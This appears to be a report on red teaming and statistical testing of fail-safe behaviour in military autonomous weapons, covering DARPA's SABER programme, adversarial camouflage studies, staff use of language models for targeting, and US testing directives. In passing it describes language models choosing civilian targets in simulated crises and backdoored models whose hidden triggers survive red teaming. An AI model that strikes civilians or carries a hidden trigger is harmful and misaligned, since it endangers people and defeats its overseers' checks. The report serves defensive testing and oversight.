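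*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots, warns that when a system merges data from several sensors, an attacker can compromise it by targeting the weakest one. Evidence from realistic combined attacks is scarce. Bastian wrote in 2025 that no work had yet combined physical, AI, cyber and electronic attacks in the way a battlefield red team needs.

### SABER's design and status

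SABER's first exercise uses an autonomous ground vehicle that has to cross rough terrain, and the red team tries to reduce its average speed. The second uses a small drone with AI that lets it finish a reconnaissance or strike mission after electronic warfare has removed human control. This second exercise is close to the problem of a weapon without a link. The programme scores the red team's effectiveness, R, as

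R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of creating the attack, on a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to one. The goal is an R 40% above the starting level by the last experiment of each exercise.

The score rewards faster and cheaper attacks as well as more damaging ones. With equal weights and all three quantities at 0.6, R is 1.67. If the team halves the time and cost but does no more damage, R rises to 2.5, a 50% improvement and enough to meet the goal. The presentation lists the drone's failure rate as its measure under attack. That would make R fall as attacks improved, so the formula should presumably use the success rate instead.

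A larger limitation is that R does not measure safety. A drone that detects the attack and withdraws as designed has failed its mission, and so has a drone that strikes the wrong truck. Anyone who uses SABER's method to test fail-safe behaviour would need to score these outcomes separately.

DARPA has spread the work among several companies. According to *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026), BAE Systems has a $3.9 million contract. Kitware (2026), which leads on physical deception, announced one for $4 million. The contract trackers BidPulsar and HigherGov list a $4.7 million contract for Lockheed Martin, running from February 2026 to January 2028. If the whole programme follows those dates, the ground exercise will end in about February 2027 and the drone exercise in about November 2027. Public sources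 describe contracts and plans but no results yet.

### Deceptive patterns seen from above

Researchers have tested deceptive patterns more openly than most other attacks, but nearly always in the laboratory or with cooperative vehicles. According to the web page for DARPA's *SABER* programme, nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings.

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) printed patterns designed to stop software from detecting cars. They filmed three cars from a building about 40 metres up and from a drone at about 60 metres. They had white-box access to the detector, YOLOv3, an older public model that they had retrained on overhead photographs.

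| Placement | Drop in the detector's confidence, on a computer | Confidence outdoors, as a share of normal |
|---|---|---|
| Sheet on the roof | 73% | 20 to 34% in a street, 21 to 75% in a car park |
| Strips around the car | 86% | 43 and 75% in a street |

The strips did better than the other attack in digital tests but worse outdoors, so a team that chose its attack from the digital results would have taken the weaker one to the range. Results in the car park also varied widely, which suggests that a result from one site is a poor guide to results at another.

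In the digital test, a random pattern on the roof cut the detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 56% to 20%, and the optimised pattern cut it to 6%. About 36 of the 50 percentage points lost could have come from simply covering the roof. Woo and Lee attribute the loss mainly to the optimised design, but their confidence figures support that explanation better than this score does. A red team should include a random sheet as a control in its flight tests before it reports that an optimised pattern defeated the model.

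Other experiments give more reasons for caution. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) built 24 patches and found them on average 24% easier to detect than the objects they were meant to hide. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) found that, in synthetic aerial images, patterns practical enough to put on a vehicle worked less well than unrestricted ones. The physical test in *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (2024) used a 1:24 scale model car and a phone camera.

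All four studies are about hiding a vehicle. Hiding mostly threatens a weapon's usefulness, since a munition that detects no target should not attack. Tests of unintended engagement need the opposite deception, in which a harmless object looks like a target or the weapon's track shifts from a selected truck to a bus.

### Language models and the staff who use them

An officer at a US-led exercise in Morocco told CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) that a decision had taken three minutes, when five years earlier it might have taken two or three hours. Staff used Project Maven, a targeting system that operators query through Anthropic's Claude language model, and a human approved the strike. If that person has to check the target's identity, the age of the sighting, nearby civilians and friendly positions, three minutes allows an average of 45 seconds for each check.

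A red team can test how well staff catch errors by planting a believable one, such as a sighting with the wrong time, and counting how often they notice it at the speed they would work in battle. It then repeats the test with some of the feeds down. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that operators tend to trust these systems too much and check less, especially when the software merges several steps of analysis into one recommendation.

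The models also make bad choices without an attacker. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports on 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 chose military actions. All three selected civilian targets. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The average score for expected civilian harm rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

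These are laboratory results from unmodified models that companies have since replaced, and Drinkall does not claim they predict how military versions behave. They are still useful for planning a test. Without a baseline, a team could blame its own false reports for strikes the model would have proposed anyway. A short test might also miss behaviour that worsens as a crisis goes on.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has tried red teaming with large groups. In one pilot, more than 200 clinicians, analysts and other participants compared three language models for summarising medical notes and giving medical advice. They reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases, according to Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025), but that count does not show how many were serious. OrangeSlices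 AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* mentions an earlier exercise, in spring 2024, that offered a cash bounty. A crowd of users is good at finding varied mistakes in a chatbot but less suited to testing weapons, which involves secret designs and a few days on a range.

### One finding, written up

The invented example below concerns a loitering munition that checks its link once a second. The munition loses permission to start attacks after three missed heartbeats, and regains it after five good checks and an operator's approval of the target.

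| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | After losing its link, the munition starts no attack until an operator approves the vehicle it is now tracking |
| Conditions | White-box team, inert munition, two similar trucks, smoke, jamming for 24 seconds with pauses of six |
| Result | The munition dived at the wrong truck in 4 of 12 runs, but in none of 12 with jamming alone and none of 12 with smoke alone |
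| Consequence | An attack on a vehicle that no operator selected |
| Cause | The software matched the approval to a track number, which had passed from truck A to truck B, and ignored when the operator sent it |
| Repair | Any break in a track creates a new number, and approvals sent before the latest link loss expire |
| Retest | None of 12 runs failed under the original attack; 1 of 12 failed when truck A passed behind a narrow wall |
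| Status | Open; the designers must detect shorter breaks in the track |

The permission record from one failed run shows how the fault developed.

| Time | Event | Permission to start an attack | Correct permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Operator has approved truck A | Yes | Yes |
| 12 s | Jamming begins | Yes | Yes |
| 14 s | Operator sends the approval again, and a relay stores it | Yes | Yes |
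| 15 s | Third heartbeat missed | No | No |
| 31 s | Smoke hides truck A, and the track moves to truck B | No | No |
| 36 s | Jamming pauses | No | No |
| 38 s | Relay delivers the stored approval | No | No |
| 41 s | Fifth good link check | **Yes** | **No** |
| 43 s | Munition begins its dive at truck B | Yes | No |
| 45 s | Third heartbeat missed after jamming resumes | No | No |

The record shows that the munition correctly lost its permission at 15 seconds and wrongly regained it at 41. Withdrawing the permission at 45 seconds came too late, because it covers only the start of an attack. A reader given only the end result might have blamed the recognition model for confusing two trucks, but retraining the model would have left the main fault in place.

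The drawback of the repair is that operators now have to approve each target again after every outage, and commanders should know this before they accept the repair. The document that describes the repair should also include the failed retest, or a later reader may assume that the designers solved the problem.

### How red teams miss failures

Scripted opponents limit what a test can show. If jamming is scheduled to start at ten o'clock from the northern hill, the crew will be ready for it, and the test will show only how they handle that attack. Opponents who make their own choices can produce very different results. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (2026) describes two NATO exercises in 2025 with Ukrainian-led opposing forces. In Estonia, about ten drone operators put two battalions out of action in half a day. Off Portugal, the opposing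 force won all five scenarios against NATO ships. The author's company works on electronic warfare systems that he says would have helped. The exercises tested whole forces rather than fail-safe software, but the results still suggest how much a scripted exercise can leave out.

Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, recommends red teaming AI against battlefield conditions that were absent from its training data. The red team therefore has to know what that data contained, which is another reason to give the team white-box access.

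Rules may also forbid the attack most likely to work. SABER excludes language models, techniques classified above secret, and cyber attacks on the blue team's command posts. DARPA also expects the vehicles to operate independently, although it leaves room to experiment with groups. Yet Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a DARPA trial in which four ground vehicles scouted and covered one another as a team. Such exclusions can be sensible for a research programme, but the report on a test before fielding should list every forbidden attack beside the claim that the ban left untested, so that readers don't assume the system passed.

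At a minimum, each finding needs a named official who must repair the fault, restrict the system's use or accept the risk in writing. A good finding achieves nothing if nobody has to act on it. DARPA will share feedback with SABER's blue teams, but the programme does not cover making their systems more robust. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* notes a wider concern that red teaming can become a performance rather than a way to reduce risk.

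Even a capable, well-supported red team may miss behaviour hidden in a model. Someone who tampers with a model can make it behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a certain marking on a vehicle. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research suggesting that such behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including red teaming. If one in a million test images contained the trigger, a random sample of 10,000 would have only about a 1% chance of including it. Buyers therefore also need to control who can alter the training data and the model. They should enforce the weapon's limits with separate software, which the hidden trigger cannot affect.

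Some systems change after they are tested. The Strategist describes electronic warfare software that learns from each encounter and updates its threat models by the hour, and argues that fixed acceptance requirements cannot work for it. The article proposes basing accountability on rigorous testing and human supervision instead, and limits the argument to unarmed systems such as jammers. But even rigorous testing covers only the version that was tested. A buyer can freeze the software during each mission and retest updates, or let it learn within limits that a separate monitor enforces. For a jammer, those limits could be a maximum power and a list of protected frequencies. A target-recognition model is harder to confine, because if it learns in flight, it may come to accept as targets vehicles that the red team never had a chance to show it.

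## Measuring whether the fail-safe behaviour works

A red team can show that a munition will sometimes dive at the wrong truck, but testers need many trials to estimate how often this would happen in service. They need to decide what to count before the first trial, because a team that decides afterwards can usually find some measure on which the system did well.

### What to count

| Measure | What testers record | How it can mislead |
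|---|---|---|
| Time to withdraw permission | Seconds from the start of the degradation until the software withdraws each permission that depended on the lost evidence | An average hides the slowest trials |
| Intended state reached | Share of all trials in which the system enters the state in its lost-link table within a set time | Testers may leave out trials they ended early |
| Wrongful restorations | Times per hour of interference that a permission returns when the true conditions do not justify it | A short test gives the software few chances to go wrong |
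| Unintended engagements | Attacks on anything the operators did not intend to target, per opportunity to attack | Good results with a working link can hide bad ones without it |
| Needless aborts | Attacks or missions abandoned although the approval and its evidence were still good | They can look like caution |
| Mission value retained | Value of the tasks completed under attack, as a share of the value completed without an attack | The answer depends on how much each task is worth |
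| Operators' predictions | Share of questions about the system's next action that operators answer correctly | Guessing is easy if the system nearly always does the same thing |

In the red team's invented finding about the two trucks, withdrawal took three seconds and the wrongful restoration lasted four. Testers should report the slowest time as well as the average, because if withdrawal took three seconds in 19 trials and a minute in the twentieth, the average would still be under six seconds. A trial in which the permission never lapses has no withdrawal time, but it still counts as a failure.

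Improving one measure can make another worse. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a chemical-weapon detector whose makers earn their bonus by catching every attack. Training then pushes the detector towards false alarms, possibly so many that it becomes unusable. Similarly, a contract that rewards only quick withdrawal of permission could produce a drone that aborts whenever its link is briefly interrupted.

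A system can also reach the right outcome for the wrong reason. A munition that stands down because its recognition software has crashed reaches the intended state, but may not do so next time. The Department of Defense therefore advises testers to check whether a system made its decision for valid reasons. To do this, they need a record of how the software assessed the situation at each moment.

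A run-time monitor can hide failures in a similar way. If the monitor rescues a drone in 30 of 299 flights, every flight ends safely even though the learned controller would have broken a limit in 10% of them. Testers should therefore count the rescues. The AI guidebook also calls for checks that the switch to the backup, and back again, is timely and reliable. Designers can easily neglect the switch back, which returns control to the component whose error triggered the switch.

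### Testing the operator's predictions

An operator who cannot see a drone has to predict what it is doing to warn other units or decide whether to send a replacement. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems divides situational awareness into perceiving the present, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. Testers can measure how well operators project by pausing a simulator when the link fails and asking them where the drone will be in two minutes and whether it is allowed to attack.

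Testers should compare an operator's score for predicting what the drone will do in an outage with a baseline. If the drone returns home in 80% of outages, an operator who always answers "it will return" scores 80% without understanding the fail-safe behaviour. Testers should report the rarer cases separately, particularly those in which the drone lands or keeps its permission to attack. They should also test tired operators handling several vehicles, because a rested operator watching one drone will probably do better than a crew in battle.

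### What each test environment can show

| Environment | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Behaviour in thousands of situations, including rare and dangerous ones | Anything the model leaves out |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test, in which the real onboard computer receives simulated sensor signals | Delays, crashes and overloaded processors | Faults in the antennas and airframe |
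| Anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves | How real antennas and receivers respond to jamming and spoofing | The effects of flight, terrain and distance |
| Live range | The whole system with real movement, weather and crews | Rare failures, because trials are few and expensive |
| Mixed live-virtual exercise, in which real vehicles and crews work with simulated ones | Large battles, shared networks and overloaded staff | Errors in the simulated parts or in the connections between them |

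Simulation is the only practical way to run very large numbers of trials. For example, 2,995 ten-minute flights would take about 500 hours of flying, which would keep a test range busy for more than a year at eight flights a day. A simulator running 100 times faster than real time would finish them in about five hours.

The Department of Defense warns that any simulation that does not run the system's actual software on its intended processor may miss important failures. Small timing errors can matter too. For example, a simulator that delivers camera images instantly will not show that the real drone compares an old image with a new position. Testers may use a fast simulator to find suspicious cases and then check them in a more faithful one, since the two are often different programs.

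Testers then have to compare the simulations with real flights. If they fly only cases in which the simulator predicts success, they learn little about whether it can predict failure. A better sample includes ordinary flights, cases near the limits, and some predicted failures that can be reproduced safely.

Early live tests can use a substitute for the finished vehicle. The Department of Defense suggests moving autonomy software from a foam hobby aircraft to a small military drone and then to a modified fighter such as the X-62A. Losing a foam aircraft costs little, so testers can try riskier recovery rules on it. But its radio and antennas differ from the final system's, so it is a poor guide to how far away a jammer could affect that system.

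### Working around the limits on live jamming

US federal law forbids wilful interference with licensed and government radio signals, so a manufacturer cannot simply jam a drone over its own land. The armed forces can transmit interference for tests, but they must agree the place, time, frequencies and power with spectrum managers and aviation officials. Other countries have their own rules, and a test whose signals cross a border may need the neighbouring country's agreement.

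A jamming test can affect a very large area. An airliner at 10,000 metres has a radio horizon of about 410 km, so a powerful enough ground transmitter could reach it from that distance. Tests that jam satellite navigation are especially disruptive because aircraft, ships, telephone networks and emergency services all use the same signals. Testers may get only a few hours at night on a remote range, with a limit on transmitter power that a real opponent would ignore.

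The team can make better use of those hours by recording the interference that reaches the drone's antenna, then replaying it through a cable in the laboratory. This lets them repeat a single live event hundreds of times after each software change. However, the recording does not respond to the drone's movements. A real drone that turned away from the jammer would receive a weaker signal, but the recording would not change.

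Testers can also put a low-power transmitter close to the drone. Because signal strength falls with the square of distance, a transmitter 100 metres away needs only a ten-thousandth of the power of one ten kilometres away. This reduces the risk to other users but changes the directions the signals come from.

A third option is to alter the data inside the drone. The Department of Defense recommends an interface that lets testers change sensor readings and inject faults. Testers could shift the drone's reported position by three kilometres without transmitting anything. This would test the geofence and the return-home rule, but not whether the receiver can detect a false signal. A few live trials are still necessary to check that the drone behaves the same way under these substitutes as it does under real interference.

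### How many trials are enough

If trials are independent and each has the same probability p of failure, the chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%. For 299 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. The bound is approximately three divided by the number of trials.

If one trial fails, the bound has to allow for either no failures or one, so it solves

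(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05.

| Trials | Failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 22% |
| 14 | 0 | 19% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |
| 299 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 473 | 1 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.1% |

The first two rows match the red team's retest of the repaired munition and the flights of the X-62A's safety filter. The bounds are one-sided, so they are lower than the upper limits of the two-sided intervals that researchers often quote, such as the 23% limit for the X-62A filter.

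One failure in 299 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. If the software stays the same, the team needs another 174 trials without a failure to bring the bound back to 1%. If the designers repair the fault, the earlier successes count towards the new version only if the repair could not have affected them, so the cautious choice is to start the trials again.

The team also has to set the number of trials in advance. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 299 trials without a failure. If its owners repeat the whole test up to five times and report only a pass, that chance rises to 22%. A good system can also fail the test. One with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials.

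Flights on the same day share weather, crews and the position of the jammer, so they are not fully independent. Suppose a team makes 23 flights on each of 13 days, and the correlation between results on the same day is 0.2. A standard correction divides the 299 flights by 1 + 22 × 0.2, or 5.4, which leaves the equivalent of about 55 independent flights. This raises the upper bound from 1% to roughly 5%. Spreading the flights over more days and sites would help more than adding flights on the same days.

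Testers may need fewer live flights if they use earlier evidence. The Department of Defense recommends Bayesian statistics, which combine what testers already know with new results. If testers decided to count a set of successful simulations as 100 successful live flights, about 200 more live successes would support the 1% bound. But the figure of 100 is a judgement, and it would be far too high if the simulator modelled jamming badly.

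The autonomy guidebook also suggests plotting failures over time and projecting when a system will be good enough. This is useful for managing repairs, but the guidebook notes that most such models ignore changes in the environment. The AI guidebook also cautions that machine-learning errors are unpredictable in both timing and size. A steady six-month fall in failures is therefore weak evidence of how the system will behave when an opponent brings a new jammer.

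### Why the bound does not cover an opponent

The 1% bound applies to the average failure rate over the conditions testers sampled. Suppose a drone always flies to the wrong landing site under one rare combination of jamming, terrain and timing. If that combination comes up in one random trial in 10,000, a test of 299 trials has about a 3% chance of including it, and even the 2,995-trial test would miss it about three times in four. An opponent who discovers the combination can create it on every mission, and the failure rate then rises from 0.01% to 100%.

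Running more random trials is an inefficient way to find worst-case failures. The Department of Defense says that systems using machine learning will typically need separate assessments of average and worst-case performance, possibly with different methods. Planned experiments can estimate the average. For the worst case, the department recommends sequential red teaming, in which each result guides the next attack, to find failures "lurking between the design points of a traditional test plan".

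### Covering combinations with fewer tests

Between random trials and a deliberate search, testers can make sure they have at least tried the obvious combinations. Six factors with three settings each give 3^6, or 729, combinations, which testers may be able to run in full in simulation but rarely on a range. A covering array is a much shorter list of tests in which every pair of settings from different factors appears at least once. Six factors form 15 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of settings, so the list has to cover 135 pairs of settings.

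NIST, the US standards institute, publishes tables of covering arrays. SigmaZone's *Covering Arrays*, a help page from a test-planning software company, gives 11 tests for five factors with three settings each. The 12 tests below, for a surveillance drone, cover all 135 pairwise combinations of settings for six such factors. Readers can check that any two columns contain all nine combinations of their settings.

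| Test | Command link | Satellite navigation | Visibility | Wind | Ground below | Phase of flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working | Good | Haze | Calm | Fields | Returning |
| 2 | Working | Jammed | Clear | Calm | Town | Outbound |
| 3 | Intermittent | Good | Clear | Strong | Fields | Outbound |
| 4 | Intermittent | Jammed | Smoke | Light | Fields | Searching |
| 5 | Intermittent | Spoofed | Haze | Calm | Woods | Searching |
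| 6 | Lost | Jammed | Haze | Light | Woods | Outbound |
| 7 | Lost | Spoofed | Clear | Light | Town | Returning |
| 8 | Lost | Good | Smoke | Strong | Town | Searching |
| 9 | Working | Spoofed | Smoke | Strong | Woods | Returning |
| 10 | Working | Good | Clear | Light | Woods | Searching |
| 11 | Intermittent | Jammed | Haze | Strong | Town | Returning |
| 12 | Lost | Spoofed | Smoke | Calm | Fields | Outbound |

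NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* points out that any set of tests covers some share of the combinations, even if it is not a full covering array. For example, if bad weather cancels test 12 of a range programme, the other 11 tests still cover 129 of the 135 pairs, or 96%, and the team can list the six pairs they missed.

Twelve tests that cover every pair of settings can cover at most 240 of the 540 combinations of three settings. None of the tests above combines a lost link, jammed satellite navigation and smoke, although an opponent might well cause all three together, so the team should add that case by hand. Covering every combination of three settings takes many more tests, and SigmaZone gives a figure of 37 tests for five factors.

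Running each test once may also miss an intermittent fault. If a pair of settings causes a failure in a third of flights, a single flight has a two-in-three chance of missing it. Flying the whole list eight times takes 96 flights and reduces that chance to about 4%.

Covering arrays suit ordinary software better than neural networks. A hand-written rule that works at wind speeds of 5 and 10 metres per second will probably work at 7. The Department of Defense warns that a learned model's output may change sharply when its input changes slightly, so testers cannot assume that the model behaves well between two settings where it passed. The department concludes that covering arrays and other standard test designs may not be enough to describe how these systems behave.

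### Searching for failures directly

A search method uses the result of each test to choose the next one. The simplest version runs a batch of random simulated flights and scores each by how close it came to breaking a claim. It keeps the flights that came closest, changes them slightly and runs them again, repeating this until it finds a failure or reaches its time limit.

The score that guides a search for failures has to reward near misses. Suppose a munition needs five good link checks, one per second, to regain permission, and the search varies the length of the pauses in jamming. A two-second pause produces two good checks and a four-second pause produces four. A pass-or-fail score rates them equally because the munition correctly remains without permission in both cases. A score that counts good checks rates the four-second pause as closer to failure, so the search tries six seconds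 and finds that the munition wrongly regains permission.

Other searches look for the boundary where behaviour changes. If a drone waits through short outages and returns home after long ones, testers can try an outage halfway between the two, then keep halving the range in which the change occurs. Seven runs narrow a two-minute range to about one second, whereas testing every second would take 120 runs. This works for a rule with one threshold but can fail for a learned model, which may have many small regions of bad behaviour scattered among good ones.

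The Department of Defense lists the Range Adversarial Planning Tool among the programs available for such searches. The department also recommends causing failures, for example by breaking a network connection or using up the computer's memory, to check that the system recovers in a controlled way. Testers can automate these tests and repeat them after every software change.

Any search in simulation may find failures caused by errors in the simulator rather than in the drone, so the team needs to reproduce each important failure on real hardware before the designers spend months on a repair. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, because another starting point or a better scoring function might have led to one.

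### Combining random trials with red-team attacks

Test teams need to report random trials and red-team attacks separately. Suppose a munition completes 299 random trials without a failure, then dives at the wrong truck in four of 12 attacks. Pooling the results gives four failures in 311 trials, or 1.3%. This rate applies neither to ordinary use nor to use against a capable opponent, and the team could make it arbitrarily small by adding easy trials.

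A more useful calculation keeps the two rates apart. If r is the failure rate in ordinary conditions, a is the rate under the attack, and q is the share of missions in which the opponent uses the attack, the overall rate is

(1 − q)r + qa.

Here r could be as high as 1%, the upper bound from the random trials, and the best estimate of a is 4 in 12, or 33%.

| Share of missions with the attack | Overall failure rate |
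|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 1% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 100% | 33% |

The opponent chooses q and will probably raise it after learning that the attack works, so a low value from last year's battles is a poor basis for approving next year's weapon. The estimate of a is also uncertain, since four failures in 12 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 65%. Once a red team finds an attack that works, testers should repeat it enough times to narrow that range.

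They can then vary the attack at random, changing the length of the pauses, the density of the smoke and the distance between the trucks. If the munition fails only when a pause lasts between 6.0 and 6.1 seconds, the opponent needs precise timing. If it fails for any pause longer than five seconds, an ordinary intermittent jammer may cause the same failure by accident, and the random trials probably did not include enough intermittent jamming. In that case the team should correct the mix of conditions and rerun the random trials.

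Some trials should remain unknown to the designers until the end. If the designers see every test condition, they may tune the recovery rules to those conditions without making the munition safer in others. The team can share a red-team attack as soon as it finds one, so that repairs can begin, but hold back new random trials and several variations of the attack to test the repaired version.

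## Making red teaming a condition of fielding

A programme manager who is late and over budget can read the red team's findings, promise a fix in the next software version and field the weapon anyway. To prevent this, the buyer has to withhold approval at each stage, from concept to fielding, until the manager has answered the findings.

### The red team's part at each stage

No country's rules lay down the procedure below, but a buyer could write it into a contract and a test plan.

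| Stage | Red team delivers | Who must answer | What blocks progress | What enters doctrine, procedures and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | A short paper on how an opponent would exploit each proposed lost-link behaviour | The commander whose forces will use the system | Nobody has chosen a lost-link behaviour or accepted its risks | A draft rule on when forces may use the system without a link |
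| Design review | An attack plan for every transition in the lost-link table | The chief designer | A claim is too vague to test, or testers cannot inject faults and record permissions | Draft procedures for each state |
| Developmental test | Findings that the designers can reproduce | The designers, then the programme manager | An attack still causes an unintended engagement, or nobody has retested a repair | Any extra steps that repairs impose on crews |
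| Operational test | Unscripted attacks on ordinary crews | The programme manager and the users' commander | The failure rate exceeds the agreed limit, or crews cannot predict what the system will do | Failed runs, rebuilt as training scenarios |
| Fielding decision | A signed list of the version tested, attacks tried, attacks forbidden and findings still open | The official who approves fielding | The list is incomplete or describes a different version | Final doctrine, with every restriction on the operators' checklist |
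| Use | New attacks based on what the enemy is doing | The unit's commander and the programme manager | A new attack works in conditions the unit expects to meet | Updated procedures and regular exercises under jamming |

Mistakes are easiest to fix at the concept stage. Suppose a draft requirement sends a loitering munition back to its launch point when its link fails. A red team could point out in an afternoon that an opponent can jam the munition on purpose and follow it to the crew. Fixing the mistake then requires rewriting only a paragraph, whereas after production has started it may require a larger battery and new software in every munition.

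By the design review, the buyer also has to secure the red team's access to the system. If the contract does not mention the training data and the trained model, the manufacturer can withhold them or charge heavily for them, and a team that planned a white-box test has to run a black-box test instead.

Repairs made during developmental testing often give crews more to do. In the hypothetical case of the two trucks, the repair required operators to approve each target again after every outage. If the software changes in March and the procedures do not change until June, crews will go three months without knowing why the munition does not carry out its orders.

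It seems better to give the red team the right to a written answer to its findings than a veto over fielding, though this is debatable. A veto would stop a programme manager from overruling the team, but it would also make the team responsible for a military decision it is badly placed to make, because it knows how the weapon fails but not what happens to troops who go without it. For the worst findings, such as an attack that repeatedly causes unintended engagements, only an official senior to the programme manager should be able to accept the risk. A senior official could still accept every risk, but investigators would know who had signed.

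### Exercises under jamming

Crews who train only with working links learn habits that fail in combat, just as the Patriot crews in Iraq had trained mainly for the wrong threat. A useful exercise cuts the link without warning and at awkward moments, such as just after an operator has approved a target. Most outages can be brief, so that crews do not learn to expect an attack every time. Before the link returns, instructors ask the crew where the vehicle is going and what it is still allowed to do. Some exercises should end with a false recovery, in which the link comes back but the reported position is wrong, because a crew that has only practised losing contact may accept the first picture it sees when contact returns.

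Switching off the radio in software is enough for most of this training, but crews still need occasional practice against real jamming. Headquarters staff need training too. An instructor can freeze one feed without telling them and see how long they keep using it.

### What the US directive requires

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires testing to give sufficient confidence that weapons work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", though it does not explicitly require a red team. A programme that tested only against a jammer following a fixed timetable would arguably fall short, because such a jammer is not adaptive. Since the countermeasures must be "practicable", programmes do not have to defeat attacks that no opponent could carry out.

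These testing duties apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, however the Pentagon buys them and whether or not its central test officials oversee the programme.

Most autonomous weapons must also pass two senior reviews. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

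| Subject | What reviewers verify before formal development | What reviewers verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations of the system, its procedures and its training have shown this |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including possible enemy action | Tests have assessed performance under those conditions |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Protective measures are in place, and somebody monitors for changes that could cause failures |
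| Correction | No separate requirement | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct bad behaviour |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The first review is the better opportunity for a red team, because officials can still reject a test plan that leaves out the team's attacks. At the second review, they have to judge the tests that were already run. The directive has them check whether those tests assessed performance under enemy action, but it sets no pass mark.

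Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews: semi-autonomous weapons, supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed platforms against urgent or mass attacks, supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Programmes must document why an exemption applies. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms or software that is not part of a weapon, so a surveillance drone or a targeting aid at headquarters needs rules from another source.

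In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews at the request of the officials who would otherwise carry them out. The waiver provision does not cover the separate testing section, so on a plain reading an urgent weapon still needs realistic tests. In practice, though, a waiver removes the senior officials who would have asked to see the test results. The provision has no expiry date, and a buyer who relies on it would do well to add one.

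The Pentagon had not published a replacement for these provisions by early December 2026.

### The manual on operational testing

The Department of Defense gave more detailed instructions in Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), which took effect in December 2024. The manual covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems in general, including some unarmed systems that the directive leaves out.

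The manual divides data into four sets. Developers train a model on the first and adjust it with the second. They share the third with testers, to check the finished model consistently. Testers keep the fourth to themselves. It shares no examples with the others, and it must include unfamiliar conditions and allow for erroneous inputs. It serves the same purpose as the trials that a test team hides from the designers, and it matters more when a contractor is under pressure to pass.

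The manual places adversarial testing under live fire testing, which traditionally meant shooting at equipment to see whether it survived. For AI, live fire testing also covers data poisoning, evasion (deceiving the model), interrogation (questioning it to obtain information) and extraction of its contents. Testers must also combine live systems with simulation to explore failures and degraded states safely. They must examine how well users can predict the system's actions, including outside the conditions its designers expected.

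These provisions would support a thorough red-team campaign, but they leave a lot to the test plan. "Degraded states" could mean several hours of pulsed jamming or one flight with the radio switched off. A programme that wants its lost-link table tested should therefore list the states and transitions in the plan.

The manual's largest gap is in the types of AI it covers. Until test methods mature, it excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, generative AI, and other advanced types. That leaves out the networks that have flown the X-62A and the language model that staff use to query Project Maven. The directive still requires testing for any weapon that contains such software, but the manual has no guidance on how to test it.

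The manual may no longer be current. Under its own terms, it is to be updated when methods for the excluded types mature, and the office that issued it has since lost most of its civilian posts. Buyers should check the Pentagon's directives website for a newer version before citing the manual in a contract.

### What triggers a retest

The directive requires testing of any changes made after a weapon's first operational test, to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. This testing must identify new "operating states", which correspond closely to the rows of a lost-link table. The Pentagon's operational-test office can order tests of each new or revised state. If the transitions between states change, the whole system may need another operational test.

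A weapon whose design is unchanged can also need a new senior review if its missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much from the approved ones that the old approval no longer covers them. A new enemy jammer alone can therefore invalidate an approval.

The manual makes the programme manager write down the criteria that will trigger further tests after fielding. An illustrative list might look like this.

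| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| New recognition model or training data | New random trials, and every red-team attack that has ever worked |
| New lost-link state or transition | That state and every route into and out of it |
| New radio, antenna or navigation receiver | Jamming and spoofing in a chamber, then a few flights |
| New enemy jammer, decoy or tactic | A copy of the attack, with variations in timing and strength |
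| New terrain, climate or type of target | Trials in those conditions, and a check on whether the approval still applies |
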